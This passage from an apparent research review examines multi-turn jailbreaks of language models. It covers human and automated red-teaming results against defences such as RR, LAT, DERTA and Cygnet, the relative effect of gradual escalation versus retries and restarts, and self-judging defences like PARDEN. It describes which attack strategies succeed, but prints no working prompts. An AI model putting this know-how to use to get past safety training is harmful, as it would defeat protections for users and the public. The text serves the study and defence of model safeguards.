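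This is somewhat reassuring, but less so for multi-turn jailbreaks than for others. The loss of quality was especially noticeable with methods that disguise a request in unusual encodings, which a conversation in ordinary language doesn't need. The two most effective methods in the study used a second language model to reword or argue for the request. Choosing the best of the 37 methods separately for each prompt gave average scores of at least 0.95 on all three safety-trained models. Grading errors surely inflated these averages, since the highest of 37 scores is the most likely to be too generous, but they can't account for most of the result.

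HarmBench, by contrast, counts a reply as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the result is wrong, such as code that doesn't run. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure the safeguards separately from the model's ability. This standard is better for a developer who wants to know whether refusals hold, because a more capable successor may produce code that runs. StrongREJECT is better for estimating what a user would have gained.

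HarmBench has its own classifier for this purpose, a version of Llama 2 13B trained on graded examples. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the classifier's agreement with human judgement as comparable to GPT-4's. Unlike GAO's bomb squad commander, none of these judges checks whether an answer would work.

### Human testers against four defences

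By 2024 several research groups had published defences that brought the ASR close to zero, but had tested them mostly with automated, single-message attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack four of these defences instead. (The first author is not the Li of the *SoK* survey.) Most of these people had already tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. They used a chat interface and had no access to the model's internals.

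All four defences protected the same model, Llama 3 8B. RR and the commercial product Cygnet disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT (latent adversarial training) trains the model to withstand disturbances to that activity. DERTA trains it to refuse later in a reply as well as at the start, which addresses researchers' finding earlier that year that safety training was shallow. The team added no output classifier or other filter.

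The study used 240 goals from HarmBench. A first tester had 30 minutes to attempt each one. If the first tester got only part of an answer, a second started over without knowing what the first had tried. A reviewer checked every apparent success, and when the reviewer rejected one, a third tester got another 30 minutes. GPT-4o then judged the conversations that people had approved, and the team counted only those it also found harmful.

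| | Human testers, several turns | Six automated methods combined, one turn |
|---|---|---|
| **Budget per goal** | 30 minutes per tester, up to three testers | Each method's default settings |
| **Judge** | Tester and reviewer, then GPT-4o | GPT-4o, then a reviewer |
| **Llama 3 8B with RR** | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| **Llama 3 8B with LAT** | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| **Llama 3 8B with DERTA** | 87.9% | 68.3% |
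| **Llama 3 8B with Cygnet** | 70.4% | 0% (from its developers' own tests) |

In the right-hand column, a goal counts as a success if any of the six automated methods achieved it, which favours the automated attacks. People still succeeded more often against every defence. Their successful attempts took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, and about 92% needed more than one turn.

Li, Han and colleagues summarize the result as more than 70% success against defences that report single-digit rates. This is accurate for Cygnet and nearly so for LAT, but human testers succeeded against RR only 51.7% of the time, and automated methods had already succeeded against DERTA on two goals in three. With 240 goals, each human figure has a sampling error of roughly 4 to 6 percentage points either way, so it is uncertain whether LAT or Cygnet did better, but RR clearly did better than the other three.

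The automated tests were also a poor guide to which defence people would find hardest. Cygnet had the best record against automated methods, but people beat it more often than they beat RR. Cygnet is meant to end a conversation when it detects harmful content, but the programming interface the testers used let them continue. Cygnet's 70.4% figure excludes everything obtained after such a detection, and including those results would raise it to 77.5%.

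GPT-4o also lowered the human success rates by rejecting 6 to 12% of the conversations that human reviewers had approved. With human reviewers alone, RR's rate would have been about 58%. On automated attempts, GPT-4o erred in the other direction. It missed none of the harmful replies in the sample that the team checked, but it often accepted partial answers or harmful text unrelated to the goal. No single pair of error rates could therefore correct both columns of the table, and requiring a person and GPT-4o to agree was a sensible precaution.

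The extra turns may not have caused the whole difference. The people in the study also brought experience and ingenuity, could choose among three temperature settings, and often had time for many attempts. Separating these effects would take a different kind of experiment. The time limit may be too short to represent a determined attacker, who needs only one goal and can spend days on it. On the other hand, few attackers will have tested three leading models professionally.

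The team published 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, an average of between five and six each. The rates in the table imply about 685 successes on HarmBench alone. The published set is smaller at least partly because the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. It also removed all the model's replies. Other researchers can use the prompts to test new defences, but these tests have the same weakness as OpenAI's replay of GAO's requests, because the prompts were written in response to an older model.

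### Recovering "unlearned" knowledge

A developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so that users can't extract it even if the model stops refusing. This is called machine unlearning. Li, Han and colleagues applied an unlearning method called RMU to Llama 3 8B and asked the testers to recover the answers to 43 questions about biology that could be misused.

The testers had no technical background in the subject and found the 30-minute limit too short, so the team removed it and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. People graded the answers by hand because HarmBench's grading instructions weren't suited to this material. The testers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than the six automated methods' combined rate. Their success rate was lower than against any of the four defences on HarmBench, but this comparison is rough because the time limits and grading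 differed.

The result suggests that RMU made at least some of the knowledge harder to reach without deleting it. The team suspects that testers who knew the field would have recovered more of it, which fits GAO's experience of working with experts.

### Tests of newer models

Later studies covered a wider range of models than Llama 3 8B, which was small even in 2024. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reports that TEMPEST, an automated method that explores several branches of a conversation, reached success rates of 97 to 100% on GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. The paper also criticizes earlier work for covering only a few models from a few companies. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) ran automated single-turn and multi-turn tests on eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their study for the network company Cisco, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, found serious weaknesses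 in every model.

Much of the evidence on the newest commercial models comes from their developers' system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a multi-turn test in which automated attackers probe the model, respond to its answers and change strategy. The judge scores the model's replies by whether they could meaningfully help with a harmful request, which is closer to StrongREJECT's standard than to HarmBench's.

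OpenAI reports a "defender success rate" for each budget of $n$ attempts, counting the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all $n$. This is essentially one minus the attack success rate (ASR) over $n$ attempts. The measure is demanding because small risks of failure add up over many attempts.

An average success rate can make the risk over many queries look small. In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra resisted prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material that the model reads, at an average rate of 99.79% over queries. If failures were independent, a model with that average would have an even chance of failing at least once in 330 queries.

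Astra did better than OpenAI's earlier models on the multi-turn test. This result is worth taking seriously because OpenAI had kept the test's attackers out of Astra's training. They were also quite different from the attackers it had trained against, so Astra can't simply have learned their tactics. The attackers react to Astra's own replies, so the test avoids the main flaw of replaying old requests.

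But the attackers were automated, and the 2024 study gives reason to doubt that a model which resists automated attackers will resist people equally well. OpenAI also switched off its production safeguards for the test, whereas GAO's investigators faced whatever safeguards the companies had in place. Astra's results therefore describe one layer of the product. They don't belong in the table above because the goals, attackers, budget and judge all differ.

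OpenAI separately evaluated Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and Astra made significant gains there too. This requires recognizing an aim from scattered messages, which the chatbots in GAO's test failed to do in time. The conversations are not necessarily jailbreaks, however, because the user may not be trying to get around safeguards.

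Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model behaved similarly to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, over several turns, although its answers tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. On a new multi-turn test of election integrity, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. After updating its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to reflect new threats, Anthropic found that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 performed comparably overall to Sonnet 4.6.

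Developers must update their tests because attackers change their methods, but comparing a score on the new version with an old score means little unless the developer also runs the older model on the new version. OpenAI gives a similar warning about comparing its own scores across system cards.

In both single-turn and multi-turn tests, Opus 5 also handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, than through the programming interface without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an application places before the conversation). Anthropic includes safety instructions in the website's system prompt. A business that builds a chatbot on the same model without such instructions may therefore see a higher failure rate than users of claude.ai do.

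## Does the conversation itself weaken safeguards, or do repeated attempts?

Each turn in a conversation gives a tester another chance to get past a model's refusals, so a success rate that rises with the number of turns is not enough to show that conversation weakens safeguards. Researchers have to compare the conversation with a similar number of attempts made another way. These comparisons suggest that much of the success of some automated methods comes from starting new conversations, and that building up to a request gradually works far better than repeating it after a refusal. What happens inside the model is less clear.

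### What repetition alone would achieve

The formula that applied to OpenAI's 325 responses, $1-(1-p)^k$, also gives the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts.

Li and colleagues put harmful requests directly to GPT-4o, and 12% succeeded. If every new attempt had the same 12% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed with probability $1-0.88^{10}$, or about 72%. This increase would require no skill from the tester and no weakening of the model's refusals.

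The calculation assumes that all goals are equally hard. If attempts always succeeded on 12% of the goals and never on the rest, ten attempts would succeed on the same 12% as one attempt. If attempts succeeded 24% of the time on half the goals and never on the other half, ten attempts would succeed on about 47% of all goals. Any variation in difficulty lowers the result, so 72% is the most that ten independent attempts can reach if each succeeds 12% of the time on average. Larsen's repeated requests showed that real goals do vary in difficulty.

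Attempts within one session also influence each other. A refusal in the history may make the next refusal more likely, but a tester may learn from it how to word the next request.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated method succeeded 35% of the time in a single turn and 86% over five turns. It attributes the gain to the method's use of feedback and to an apparent erosion of the model's defences. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, could succeed at least once up to 88% of the time, so repetition alone might have produced nearly the same result. Repetition would fall well short of 88% if the goals varied a lot in difficulty, so the figures don't rule out erosion either.

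*MultiBreak* (2026) removes the advantage of extra attempts by allowing one try per prompt or conversation. For the same harmful goals, conversations succeeded more often than single prompts, and the gap grew with the number of turns. However, a separate system generated the single prompts, and the benchmark groups its conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak required. The conversations had apparently worked at least once before, which gave them an advantage in this comparison.

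A more direct test would measure the chance of failure at each turn among sessions in which the safeguards had held until then. If conversation weakens safeguards, this chance should rise even when the request stays the same. If only repetition matters, it should stay level or fall, because attacks on the easiest goals succeed first, leaving harder ones.

### How much comes from starting over

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five published automated jailbreak methods on the same 159 HarmBench goals and four target models. They first gave each method its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target model. They then allowed at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restart after a failure.

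Three of the methods lost between 12 and 36 percentage points, depending on the target model. One of them fell from 81.1% to 45.9% on GPT-5. These are the methods that can restart with a new plan, switch to another approach or repeatedly return to an earlier point. Much of their success therefore came from searching through many conversations or versions of a conversation. The other two methods changed by only −8 to +5 points, although their original settings may not have used all 50 exchanges.

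Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between the methods while keeping the budget fixed. The part that writes the messages made the largest difference. The two methods that did best in this test write each message in response to the conversation so far, while the other three plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the top two methods may make better use of the model's replies.

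A tester can learn from a model's replies without changing the model. For example, a tester could use a refusal in one session to word a better request in the next, where the model would have no record of the first. A tester who adapts to replies would still do better than one who sends prepared messages, even if conversation length had no effect on any model.

Li and colleagues measured how much this kind of adaptation helps, with a limit of seven turns and a constant number of retries. Against GPT-4o, a program with a single fixed plan succeeded on 54% of the goals. Using automatic scores to choose among several plans raised this to 64%, and having a language model choose after reviewing the whole conversation raised it to 82%. The three versions ranked in the same order on three other models. The number of turns can't explain the increase, though the second and third versions also had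 more plans to choose from.

Repeating a whole conversation can help a jailbreak succeed even without a new strategy. Zhang and colleagues compared a method that used a prepared pool of strategies with one that kept a single general strategy and relied on chance to vary its messages. After enough runs, the two had similar success rates. The single-strategy method needed fewer runs, since most of its successes came in the first few.

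### Building up to a request

Li and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a conversation's length from that of its content. They tested each of 100 harmful goals in three ways: asking directly, repeating the request with small changes in wording after each refusal, and starting with safe, related topics before gradually moving towards the request. The second and third approaches produced conversations of comparable length, and the same judge graded all three.

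| | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct request | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Up to ten retries in the same session | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Gradual escalation, up to ten turns | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |
| Ceiling for ten independent attempts (calculated) | 98% | over 99% | 72% | 40% |

Retrying raised the success rate by only 2 to 6 percentage points over the direct request, while escalation beat retrying by 35 to 59 points. With 100 goals, differences that large aren't due to chance. Having more messages in the session was not enough to produce the effect.

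The calculated row complicates the conclusion, because escalation did about as well as ten independent attempts could have done at best, or worse. The actual retries fell far below that ceiling, likely because the goals varied so much in difficulty that repetition could add little, or because earlier refusals stayed in the session and encouraged more.

Li and colleagues didn't test ten direct requests, each in a fresh session, which would separate these explanations. If fresh attempts on GPT-4o also succeeded only around 18% of the time, the build-up would explain the rest. If they reached 70%, escalation would have no advantage over starting again, and the more interesting result would be that earlier refusals in a conversation protect the model.

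The choice of judge adds some doubt. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same escalation method on GPT-4o, it succeeded 86.8% of the time according to the method's own judge, but 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Li and colleagues used a different judge, which may be better. But a lenient judge would inflate the success rate of escalation more than that of retrying, because escalation produces more replies that are neither refusals nor really harmful.

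In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the number of turns fixed and varied the sequence of questions leading up to the final request. The questions were labeled by how malicious they were. The tester asked them in order of increasing maliciousness, asked them in random order, or used only questions from the lowest level. The researchers tested seven open models on 50 final requests under each arrangement.

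Li and colleagues describe rising order as the strongest on every model, but on three of the seven it only tied with one of the alternatives. On three others it led the better alternative by 4 to 8 points, which could easily be chance with 50 requests. It had a clear advantage over both alternatives only on Llama 3, at 82% against 46% and 48%. The milder questions also had an effect without any escalation. They reached 46% on Llama 3, all of which Li and colleagues record as a gain over the starting rate.

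They then compared seven escalating schedules with the same number of steps and the same end point. Success on Llama 3 ranged from 20% to 96%, and no schedule was best for every model. Some of this is probably variation between runs, since what appears to be the same steady schedule scored 74% on ChatGLM in one experiment and 96% in the other. Such variation is less likely to explain the 76-point spread on Llama 3, and the number of turns can't explain it.

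In a further test, Li and colleagues examined the components of a method that pursues several lines of approach to the same goal. Raising the number of lines from one to five increased success, but each added line helped less, as would be expected from repeated attempts. Removing the chain of intermediate reasoning within each line substantially reduced success on all three models tested. For this method, the build-up within a conversation seems to have mattered more than the number of conversations.

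The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Zhang and colleagues kept the goals and models the same and reduced the number of exchanges and restarts. Li and colleagues kept the length roughly the same and changed what the messages contained. A fresh start could well help an attacker a lot, while another request in a session full of refusals hardly helps.

### How much of the history the last request needs

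A conversation may have to be long for the tester to find a request that works, even if the model doesn't need the whole history to answer it. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took the tester's messages from successful attacks, removed the earliest ones and sent the rest unchanged in a new session. The target model wrote new replies. Wei and colleagues call the smallest number of final messages that still works the effective horizon:

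$$H_{\text{eff}}=\min\{k\in\{1,\dots,j\}:\ \tilde v_{j,k}\geq v_j-\epsilon\}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score that the original attack reached at turn $j$, and $\tilde v_{j,k}$ is the score after replaying only the last $k$ messages. The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for a small drop in score. If a five-turn attack works again with only its last two messages, the effective horizon is 2, or 0.4 of the original length.

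Wei and colleagues applied this to two automated methods, each against a different Llama model, using 200 goals and at most five turns per attack. Attacks of three or more turns needed between 50% and 60% of their messages on average. One method produced few five-turn attacks, so the team ran it on 1,500 goals and obtained 111 successful ones, which needed 51% of their messages.

A two-turn attack needs either half of its messages or all of them to succeed. The share needed averaged 0.73 and 0.68, so the last message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases. In those cases, the model didn't need to have complied with anything beforehand.

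Testers may still have needed the earlier turns to find the last message. Wei and colleagues make this point themselves, and it fits other evidence that testers benefit from seeing how a model responds. Some of the apparent weakening of a model's safeguards during a conversation may come from testers gradually improving their wording.

The figure of about half is hard to interpret, however, because it apparently rests on one replay for each length. The model's replies are partly random, so a lucky replay can make the horizon too short and an unlucky one can make it too long. Suppose each replay has a 20% chance of working, whatever its length. Among the five-turn attacks that work again at some length, the average share of messages needed would be

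$$\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\cdot0.2\cdot0.8^{k-1}}{1-0.8^5}\approx0.51$$

For two-turn attacks, the same assumption gives 0.72. These figures almost exactly match those Wei and colleagues measured for the method they ran on 1,500 goals, even though the conversation history has no influence in this example.

A success rate of 20% per replay may be unrealistically low. At that rate, about a third of the five-turn attacks would have failed again at every length, including the full one, leaving their effective horizon undefined. Counting these cases would help check whether the rate is realistic. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays, which would show directly how the chance of success changes as the history gets shorter.

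### What the model may pick up from the transcript

If a conversation does weaken refusals, the most obvious cause is the model's own earlier replies. A language model continues the text it receives, so a chatbot that has answered every question so far is more likely to answer the next one. By the same reasoning, it should refuse again after a series of refusals.

The experiment with retries and escalation fits this explanation but doesn't isolate it, because escalation changed both the model's replies and the user's messages. The messages alone could have had the effect, for example by making the final request look like part of a legitimate project. A cleaner experiment would keep the user's messages the same and change only whether the earlier replies comply. The replays by Wei and colleagues show that earlier compliance isn't always necessary, since many two-turn attacks worked without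 the first turn.

A related cause is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. If a user gives a model several English words with their French translations, followed by one more English word, the model will usually translate it into French. Similarly, examples of a chatbot answering harmful questions could teach the model to answer the next one.

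*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) cites *Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) among its evidence that safety depends strongly on the length and structure of the context. A "shot" is an example in the input. The examples probably have a weaker effect in an ordinary multi-turn jailbreak, because a ten-turn conversation contains at most nine earlier replies, many of them harmless. If about half of the messages are often enough for the jailbreak to succeed, a large number of examples can't be essential.

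A model may also be less likely to refuse harmful requests after a long conversation if developers trained its refusals mostly on short ones. Scale AI's 2024 test results are consistent with this, but the testers' skill and extra attempts could also explain them.

The experiment by Li and colleagues provides some evidence that length alone does not weaken safeguards. Allowing up to ten retries made sessions much longer than a single request but barely changed the success rate. However, those sessions consisted largely of refusals, and some people have much longer conversations with chatbots than ten turns. A better test of length would place the same request after many turns of harmless small talk.

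### Representations of harm and refusal

Researchers can also look for changes inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, that depends on the token and the text before it. Researchers can treat this list as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, just as two numbers give a position on a map.

A direction in that space is like north on the map. To find a direction for harm, researchers average the representations of harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones:

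$$v_{\text{harm}}=\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

They can then calculate how far along this direction a new text lies. If harmful texts usually lie further along it than harmless ones, the direction separates the two groups. A common measure of this separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

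Husieva and Alvarez describe two earlier results that rely on such directions. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a single direction whose removal suppresses refusals for a wide range of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that harmfulness and refusal are represented at different places in the input. At the last token of the user's request, representations group by whether the request is harmful, while at the marker that ends the turn, they group by whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues also changed the representations and observed the effects, so their evidence is not only correlational.

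Husieva and Alvarez tested whether harmfulness and refusal also diverge over several turns. They used three automated methods to attack Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with 20 attempts per goal and up to ten turns per attempt. They found the directions using 100 harmful goals, each paired with a harmless goal on the same topic. Without this pairing, a direction might separate chemistry from cooking rather than harmful from harmless.

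The models also received four versions of the conversation: the full history, only the latest message, the whole conversation in a single message, and the harmful goal placed after harmless filler turns. Comparing these versions helps separate the effect of what the user said earlier from the effect of the number of turns.

Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart in the models' representations as they went on, most clearly in the middle and later layers. Separation was best with the full history and generally worse when the researchers removed the history or compressed it into one message, so the models were evidently combining information from several turns. This is evidence against the idea that multi-turn jailbreaks work by keeping the harm out of the model's representations, because the separation should then have become worse as the attacks progressed.

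Husieva and Alvarez use the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones as a stand-in for refusal. The direction for harm was only weakly aligned with it, so they conclude that a model may represent a conversation as increasingly harmful without becoming correspondingly more likely to refuse.

Some of this may have less interesting explanations. Husieva and Alvarez point out that later messages in an attack tend to be more explicit, so they should be easier to recognise. The main multi-turn direction also comes from comparing attack conversations with harmless dialogues, so it may partly capture the style of the attacks. Directions from different attack methods weren't very similar, which one would expect if style played a part.

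A direction based on successful and failed attacks is also an imperfect measure of refusal, since an attack can fail because the model gives a useless answer without refusing. The study is correlational and covers only three fairly small models. Researchers could test the explanation by strengthening the refusal direction late in a conversation and checking whether the model starts refusing again while its representation of harm stays the same.

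An earlier study seems to point the other way. Husieva and Alvarez report that Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B's representations of its own replies moved towards the harmless region as an attack progressed. The earlier study used five hand-made attacks of one type. It also measured the model's replies, while Husieva and Alvarez measured the user's messages, so both results could be right. A model might represent a user's request as harmful and its own answer as fairly harmless.

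Bullwinkel and colleagues also found similar representations when they compressed a conversation into a single turn. This suggests that the content matters more than the division into turns, at least for the reply. Husieva and Alvarez found that compression generally reduced the separation in the user's messages, so the division may matter somewhat more for those messages.

### Long conversations without a tester

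Safeguards can also fail in long conversations when nobody is trying to defeat them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about ChatGPT users in distress, acknowledges that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, a chatbot correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period gives an answer that goes against the safeguards.

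The statement is important because OpenAI can see how its product behaves in ordinary use and had little to gain from exaggerating the problem. But it contains no measurements of the decline. The example also doesn't show that the risk per message increases, since even a small constant risk adds up over many replies.

Later figures from OpenAI indicate improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

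OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates for the second set of figures. But a share can grow by half only if it starts at two-thirds or less, so the earlier system must have failed at least a third of the suicide and self-harm tests. OpenAI designed the 2026 tests around especially difficult cases, so this result doesn't contradict the 95% figure, but readers can't treat the two as a trend.

The 2026 tests may also measure a different problem from the one OpenAI described in 2025, in which safety training becomes less effective as messages accumulate. The 2026 tests check whether a model takes into account an earlier user message that changes the meaning of a later request. A model could fail them by overlooking that message, even if it still refused recognisably dangerous requests as reliably as ever.

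These problems call for different remedies. Training the model to connect earlier warning signs should help if it overlooks them, but if its refusals weaken, it may recognise the danger and still answer. Developers could tell which problem a model has by making the same clearly dangerous request at the start of one conversation and after hundreds of harmless messages in another. OpenAI reports no such comparison alongside its 2026 figures.

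## Can a model recognise harmful text that it wrote itself?

In most experiments, models can recognise harmful text that they wrote themselves, at least when the text is obviously harmful and they see it in a new session. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each flagged 98% of a small set of their own harmful replies. Some models also flag many harmless replies, which makes this ability less useful. The main experiments used single requests and single replies, so they provide little evidence about harm spread over a conversation.

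### Why judging might be easier than refusing

A chatbot writes its reply one token at a time and can't take back what it has already written. If the reply opens by agreeing to help, the model will most likely continue by helping, so it is committed before it has written any harmful detail. *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (Zhang, Zhang and Foerster, 2024) calls this the "auto-regressive trap". A model that judges a finished reply has the full text before it decides whether the reply is harmful.

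Judging a text is also simpler than responding to a jailbreak. Training rewards a chatbot for doing what users ask and for refusing harmful requests, and a jailbreak makes these aims conflict. They don't conflict when a user asks whether a text is harmful, because the chatbot can help by answering honestly.

A judge that reads only the reply never sees the wording that got past the refusals. Testers choose unusual phrasing, but the model's answer tends to be ordinary prose. For example, *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tested Arabic language models with 8,270 harmful prompts in standard Arabic and in five regional varieties. Two of the three main models complied more often with the regional versions, but 1,418 of 1,440 sampled replies were in standard Arabic, so a judge of the replies would hardly ever have to deal with dialect.

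Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. This answers the objection that a model able to see what is wrong with its answer could have avoided writing it. One of their test tasks was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. With nine variables there are 512 combinations to search, but checking one only requires reading through the formula.

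I don't think this argument carries over to jailbreaks very well, because a model doesn't have to search for a refusal. It can always write that it won't help. If models recognise more harm than they avoid, this is more likely because the request and the opening of their own reply push them towards complying than because a safe answer is hard to find.

### The generation-discrimination gap

The generation-discrimination gap is the difference between how well a model recognises bad output and how well it avoids producing it. Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, credit their colleague Alex Gray with the original name, "generator-discriminator gap". Their main task was summarising one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They trained each model to write summaries, judge whether a summary had flaws, and write critiques, so the judge had no knowledge that the writer lacked.

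To measure the gap, they had the model write several answers to the same question and pick the one it rated best. People then compared the pick with an ordinary answer from the same model. A model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones wins half of these comparisons. With $N$ answers to choose from, the highest possible win rate is

$$1-\frac{1}{2N}$$

which is 75% for the two answers used in the main results. The amount by which the win rate exceeds 50% is the gap. A model can't inflate it by condemning everything, because it has to prefer one answer to another.

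The gap was positive on every task except where a model couldn't do the task at all. On summaries and the logic task, models were better at picking the better answer than at writing critiques that would have identified it. On addition and reading comprehension, they were better at writing the critiques. Larger models did not close this second gap, between picking and critiquing, on summaries, so they still didn't put into words some of what they could detect. Without help, the human raters who supplied the ground truth for the summaries found only 27% of the flaws that other people had deliberately planted.

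None of this concerned safety. For harmful requests, a simple version of the gap is

$$\text{gap}=P(\text{recognises the harm})-P(\text{avoids a harmful answer})$$

with both probabilities taken over the same set of harmful requests. If a model labels 90 of 100 requests as harmful but gives safe answers to only 60, the gap is 30 percentage points. Unlike the measurement on summaries, this one can be inflated. A model that calls everything harmful gets a perfect score for recognition, so the gap means little without the rate of false alarms.

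### A second instance as the judge

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) tested the most direct approach. They pasted a reply into a fixed prompt and asked another instance of a language model whether the text was harmful. The second instance could be the same model that wrote the reply, but it had no access to the conversation.

One study collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies each from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, then had each model judge both sets. It also varied whether the question came before or after the text.

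| Judge | Replies from | Harmful replies flagged (question before / after) | Harmless replies flagged (question before / after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% / 98% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% / 98% | 42% / 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% / 100% | 80% / 38% |

If the system blocks every flagged reply, a jailbreak succeeds only when the judge misses it, which is why Phute and colleagues describe the remaining success rate as virtually zero. But Llama 2 also flagged harmless text. When the prompt asked whether a text was harmful before showing it, the model flagged even instructions for opening a spreadsheet. Moving the question to the end cut false alarms on its own replies from 42% to 9%, apparently because a model told to look for harm is more likely to flag whatever follows.

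The test was small and fairly easy. With about 50 harmful replies, a measured detection rate of 98% is compatible with a true rate of 90%, and no false alarms in 50 harmless replies is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%. For Llama 2, the team also used only explicitly harmful replies, leaving out the borderline ones that are hardest to judge. They collected the replies before applying the filter, so nobody was trying to get answers that would evade it.

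Both models caught slightly fewer of their own harmful replies than of the other model's, but the difference was one or two replies. A test like this is also unlikely to reveal a model's leniency towards its own text, because the judge was not told who wrote the reply.

### Asking the model to repeat itself

Zhang and colleagues suspected that a yes-or-no question was the wrong way to find out what a model had learned. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but usually not to label texts as harmful or harmless. The researchers call this mismatch between training and use a domain shift. The models they tested sometimes declined to give a label or answered that they needed more context.

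The PARDEN method asks the model to repeat its own reply and treats a refusal as a sign that the reply is harmful. A chatbot readily repeats harmless text, but a request to repeat harmful text resembles the requests it learned to refuse. The request to repeat also leaves out the jailbreak's wording, and the model sees the full reply before it starts writing.

A program has to tell a copy from a refusal. PARDEN does this with the BLEU score, a measure from machine translation that counts how many short runs of words two texts have in common, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a reply $y$ and a threshold $t$, it raises an alarm if

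$$\text{BLEU}\big(y,\ \text{repeat}(y)\big)<t$$

Harmless replies scored 0.95 on average, since the models copied them almost word for word, while harmful replies averaged 0.44. Raising the threshold catches more harmful replies but also flags more harmless ones that the models copied imperfectly.

The main test used 484 harmful replies from Llama 2 7B and 552 harmless ones. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues used the question from *LLM Self Defense* and flagged a reply when the model's preference for "yes" over "no" passed a threshold. They then tried other combinations of models and a second type of harmful text, mostly insults and threats. The table gives the share of harmless replies flagged when each method catches 90% of the harmful ones.

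| Judge | Harmful replies | False alarms with the question | False alarms with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Its own, to harmful instructions | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B's, to harmful instructions | 66.7% | 7.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Its own insults and threats | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Claude 2.1's insults and threats | 13.4% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Its own, to harmful instructions | 94.8% | 100% |

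A judge that flagged 90% of all replies at random would have a false alarm rate of 90%, so Mistral 7B showed no ability to recognise harmful text by either method. Its developers had given it little safety training, and Zhang and colleagues didn't expect it to refuse. Repetition works only if the model already tends to refuse, which is an important limit on the approach.

Repetition did better than the question in nine of the ten comparisons in which the judge had safety training. The exception was Claude 2.1 judging Llama 2's replies to harmful instructions, where both methods had the same detection rate but the question had a slightly lower false alarm rate (1.1% against 1.3%). Claude 2.1 detected 69% of its own insults and threats with the question and 90% with repetition, which also produced fewer false alarms.

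The training explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training. PARDEN's prompt includes a few worked examples of repetition, but the question had none. The question separated harmful from harmless replies with an AUROC of 0.92. Repeating the full reply scored 0.95 with examples and 0.94 without them, so roughly half of the advantage may have come from the examples.

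The model doesn't need to repeat much of the reply. Five tokens were enough for an AUROC of 0.94 when the prompt included examples. Repeating 60 tokens worked slightly better than repeating the full reply, because small copying errors accumulate in long texts. This fits the finding that safety training mainly affects how replies begin. If the model is going to refuse, it usually does so at once.

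### How many alarms would be false

Cutting false alarms from 24.8% to 2.0% is a large improvement, but harmful replies are rare in ordinary use, and that changes what an alarm means. If $\pi$ is the share of replies that are harmful, the share of alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

where TPR is again the share of harmful replies caught and FPR the share of harmless replies flagged.

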